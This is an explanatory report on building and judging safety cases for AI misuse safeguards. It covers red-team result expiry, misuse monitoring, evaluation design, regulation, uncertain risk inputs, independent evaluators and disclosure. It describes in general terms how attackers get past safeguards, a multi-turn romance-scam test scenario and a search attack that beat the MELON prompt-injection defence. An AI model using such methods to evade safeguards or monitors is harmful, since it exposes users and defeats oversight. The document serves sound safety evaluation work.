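If new attack methods that defeat the safeguards arrive twice a year on average, a test result has a 61% chance of still holding after three months and a 14% chance after a year. A developer that wanted to be at least 80% sure that the result still held would need to test again after about six weeks. The rate is hard to know, but past releases and bug bounties provide some evidence.

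An expiry date works even when the developer hasn't noticed a new attack. Some events should end a claim before that date. AISI lists developments outside the company, such as the discovery of new ways to get around safeguards, and changes to the product, such as letting customers train the model further. A new filter or a new way for the model to use tools should also count, because either could allow attacks that the red-teamers couldn't have tried.

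#### What incident data can show

Incident data help only if the developer knows how much misuse its monitoring misses. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method in which Claude writes a short safety assessment after each response. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

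Since June 2026, the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, so an incident count based on those other methods alone would have been too low. The 78% figure may also overstate performance, because it measures agreement with another classifier, and misuse that both overlook doesn't lower the score.

Red-teamers could check this more directly by attacking the live service without warning the staff who monitor it. If the staff caught 45 of 50 planted attacks, a low count of real incidents would be more believable, at least for attacks like the planted ones.

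### Anthropic's advice on better tests

A safety case still depends on the quality of its tests. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) argues that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" and recommends ways to design, run and report such tests.

According to Business Standard, the company recommends starting with a clear question about the behaviour being tested and involving subject experts who can say what harmful and good answers look like. Developers should measure unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. They should also use new and varied test data, because a model may recognise old questions from its training.

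Anthropic also wants tests to cover whole conversations. One model plays the user and reacts to the tested model's answers, so the conversation can differ each time. In one example, the user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each of the user's questions may look harmless, but together they suggest the user is looking for vulnerable people.

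The model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point in the conversation. This is stricter than scoring each message separately, because each turn gives the model another chance to fail.

Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic recommends checking automated judges against human experts, stating the statistical uncertainty and describing the set-up well enough for others to repeat the test. Few of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

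These recommendations would fix many faults in existing benchmarks, but they would mainly strengthen the claims that a system passed a test and that it resists certain methods. A simulated user who reacts to refusals is closer to a real attacker than a stored list of prompts. However, Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini 4 Argon showed how much the result depends on which model plays the attacker. A developer would still need to compare the simulated user with the people it is worried about before making claims about them.

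### What official texts require

Official guidance in the United States and Europe doesn't treat a good score on a fixed benchmark as enough to show that a misuse risk is mitigated. NIST's draft voluntary guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), includes measuring misuse risk as one of several tasks, alongside anticipating misuse, managing the risk before release and responding to misuse afterwards. A separate NIST draft on automated benchmark evaluations, published in January 2026, covers how to choose a benchmark for a stated purpose, run it and report the results. Following it would make a score more trustworthy, but the score still wouldn't cover attacks outside the test.

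The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to safeguards that are robust enough to withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. They also generally have to use independent outside evaluators and update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. The code lists benchmarks as one type of evaluation, alongside red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people. A developer with only a fixed test would struggle to show that its safeguards withstand an attacker who adapts to them.

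Some laws depend more on what companies promise. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them set many of its standards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, note that new legislation increasingly uses these frameworks to hold companies to account. If a company's framework says that a certain refusal rate on a fixed benchmark is good enough, as xAI's did in 2025, a regulator who checks only whether the company followed its framework may have to accept that rate.

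The audits that Illinois's SB 315 provides for have the same problem. An auditor can find out whether a company ran the tests it described, on the version it sold, and reported the results honestly. Those checks would catch the kind of gaming Volkswagen did. But if the auditor has to use the company's own standard, the audit can't show whether meeting that standard protects anyone from an attacker who changes methods.

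### Are the numbers just guesses?

Many inputs to a safety case are uncertain, such as how many people will attempt a rare crime next year and how long they will keep trying. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Epoch AI, a research organisation, examined the tests developers use to measure biological risk and concluded that they provide only limited information, partly because they may miss physical obstacles to making a weapon.

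A developer can respond by choosing pessimistic values, but several of these together can raise the estimate greatly. If the invented developer doubles its estimates of attackers, damage and patience, and halves the delay from safeguards, the damage added rises from $1.7 million to about $82 million a year. An assistant that was well within the limit would then exceed it by a wide margin. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations this conservative risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

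A calculation with poor inputs is still useful for deciding what to measure next. In the example, the developer would learn more from another month of red-teaming than from a better estimate of how much damage a success would do. The developer could also make a narrower claim with fewer guesses, such as that novices need about 20 extra weeks to get past the safeguards. A red team can test that claim. The developer needs to know how many attackers exist and how much damage they would cause only if it wants to claim that the overall risk is low.

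Waiting for certainty also carries risk, so a developer can reasonably act on weak evidence of danger. Epoch AI, for example, thought the evidence on biological risk was weak but still judged that Anthropic had been largely justified in adding stronger protections. A developer still needs strong evidence before it announces that the danger is under control.

### Can developers grade themselves?

The company that sells a model usually also chooses the tests, sets the pass mark and writes the report. Its staff may be careful and honest, but delaying a release can cost the company a lot of money. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches and then resigned. Robinson believes that the companies building AI aren't being nearly careful enough. He knew how the reports were produced, although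 his resignation doesn't show that any particular result was wrong.

Outside evaluators can help establish whether a risk is mitigated if they have enough access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they assess. Anthropic also publishes its own Risk Reports every three to six months and has independent outsiders review them.

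This is much better than self-assessment, though the company still decides whom to let in. It would help if evaluators could choose their own attacks, set the pass mark before seeing the results, and publish a negative conclusion without the company's approval. They also need more time than the few days some testers now get.

### Does disclosure help attackers?

A full account of which attacks failed and which nearly worked would help future attackers. Anthropic gives this as one reason for not publishing everything relevant to its safety work. Another is that some of the information is commercially sensitive, which is a weaker reason to withhold evidence from the public.

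Most of the information readers need doesn't reveal how to bypass safeguards. A company can publish the type of attacker, the hours of red-teaming, the version tested, the expiry date and the response time without including any prompts. The list of methods covered is more sensitive, because attackers may try methods missing from it. A company could describe the methods broadly to the public and give evaluators the details. UK AISI recommends a similar division, in which outsiders review the full justification and the company publishes a version with sensitive parts removed.

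Secrecy also means that fewer outsiders can look for weaknesses, and it may not hold attackers back for long. Nasr and colleagues' search attack usually beat the defence MELON on one model, even without information about how MELON worked.
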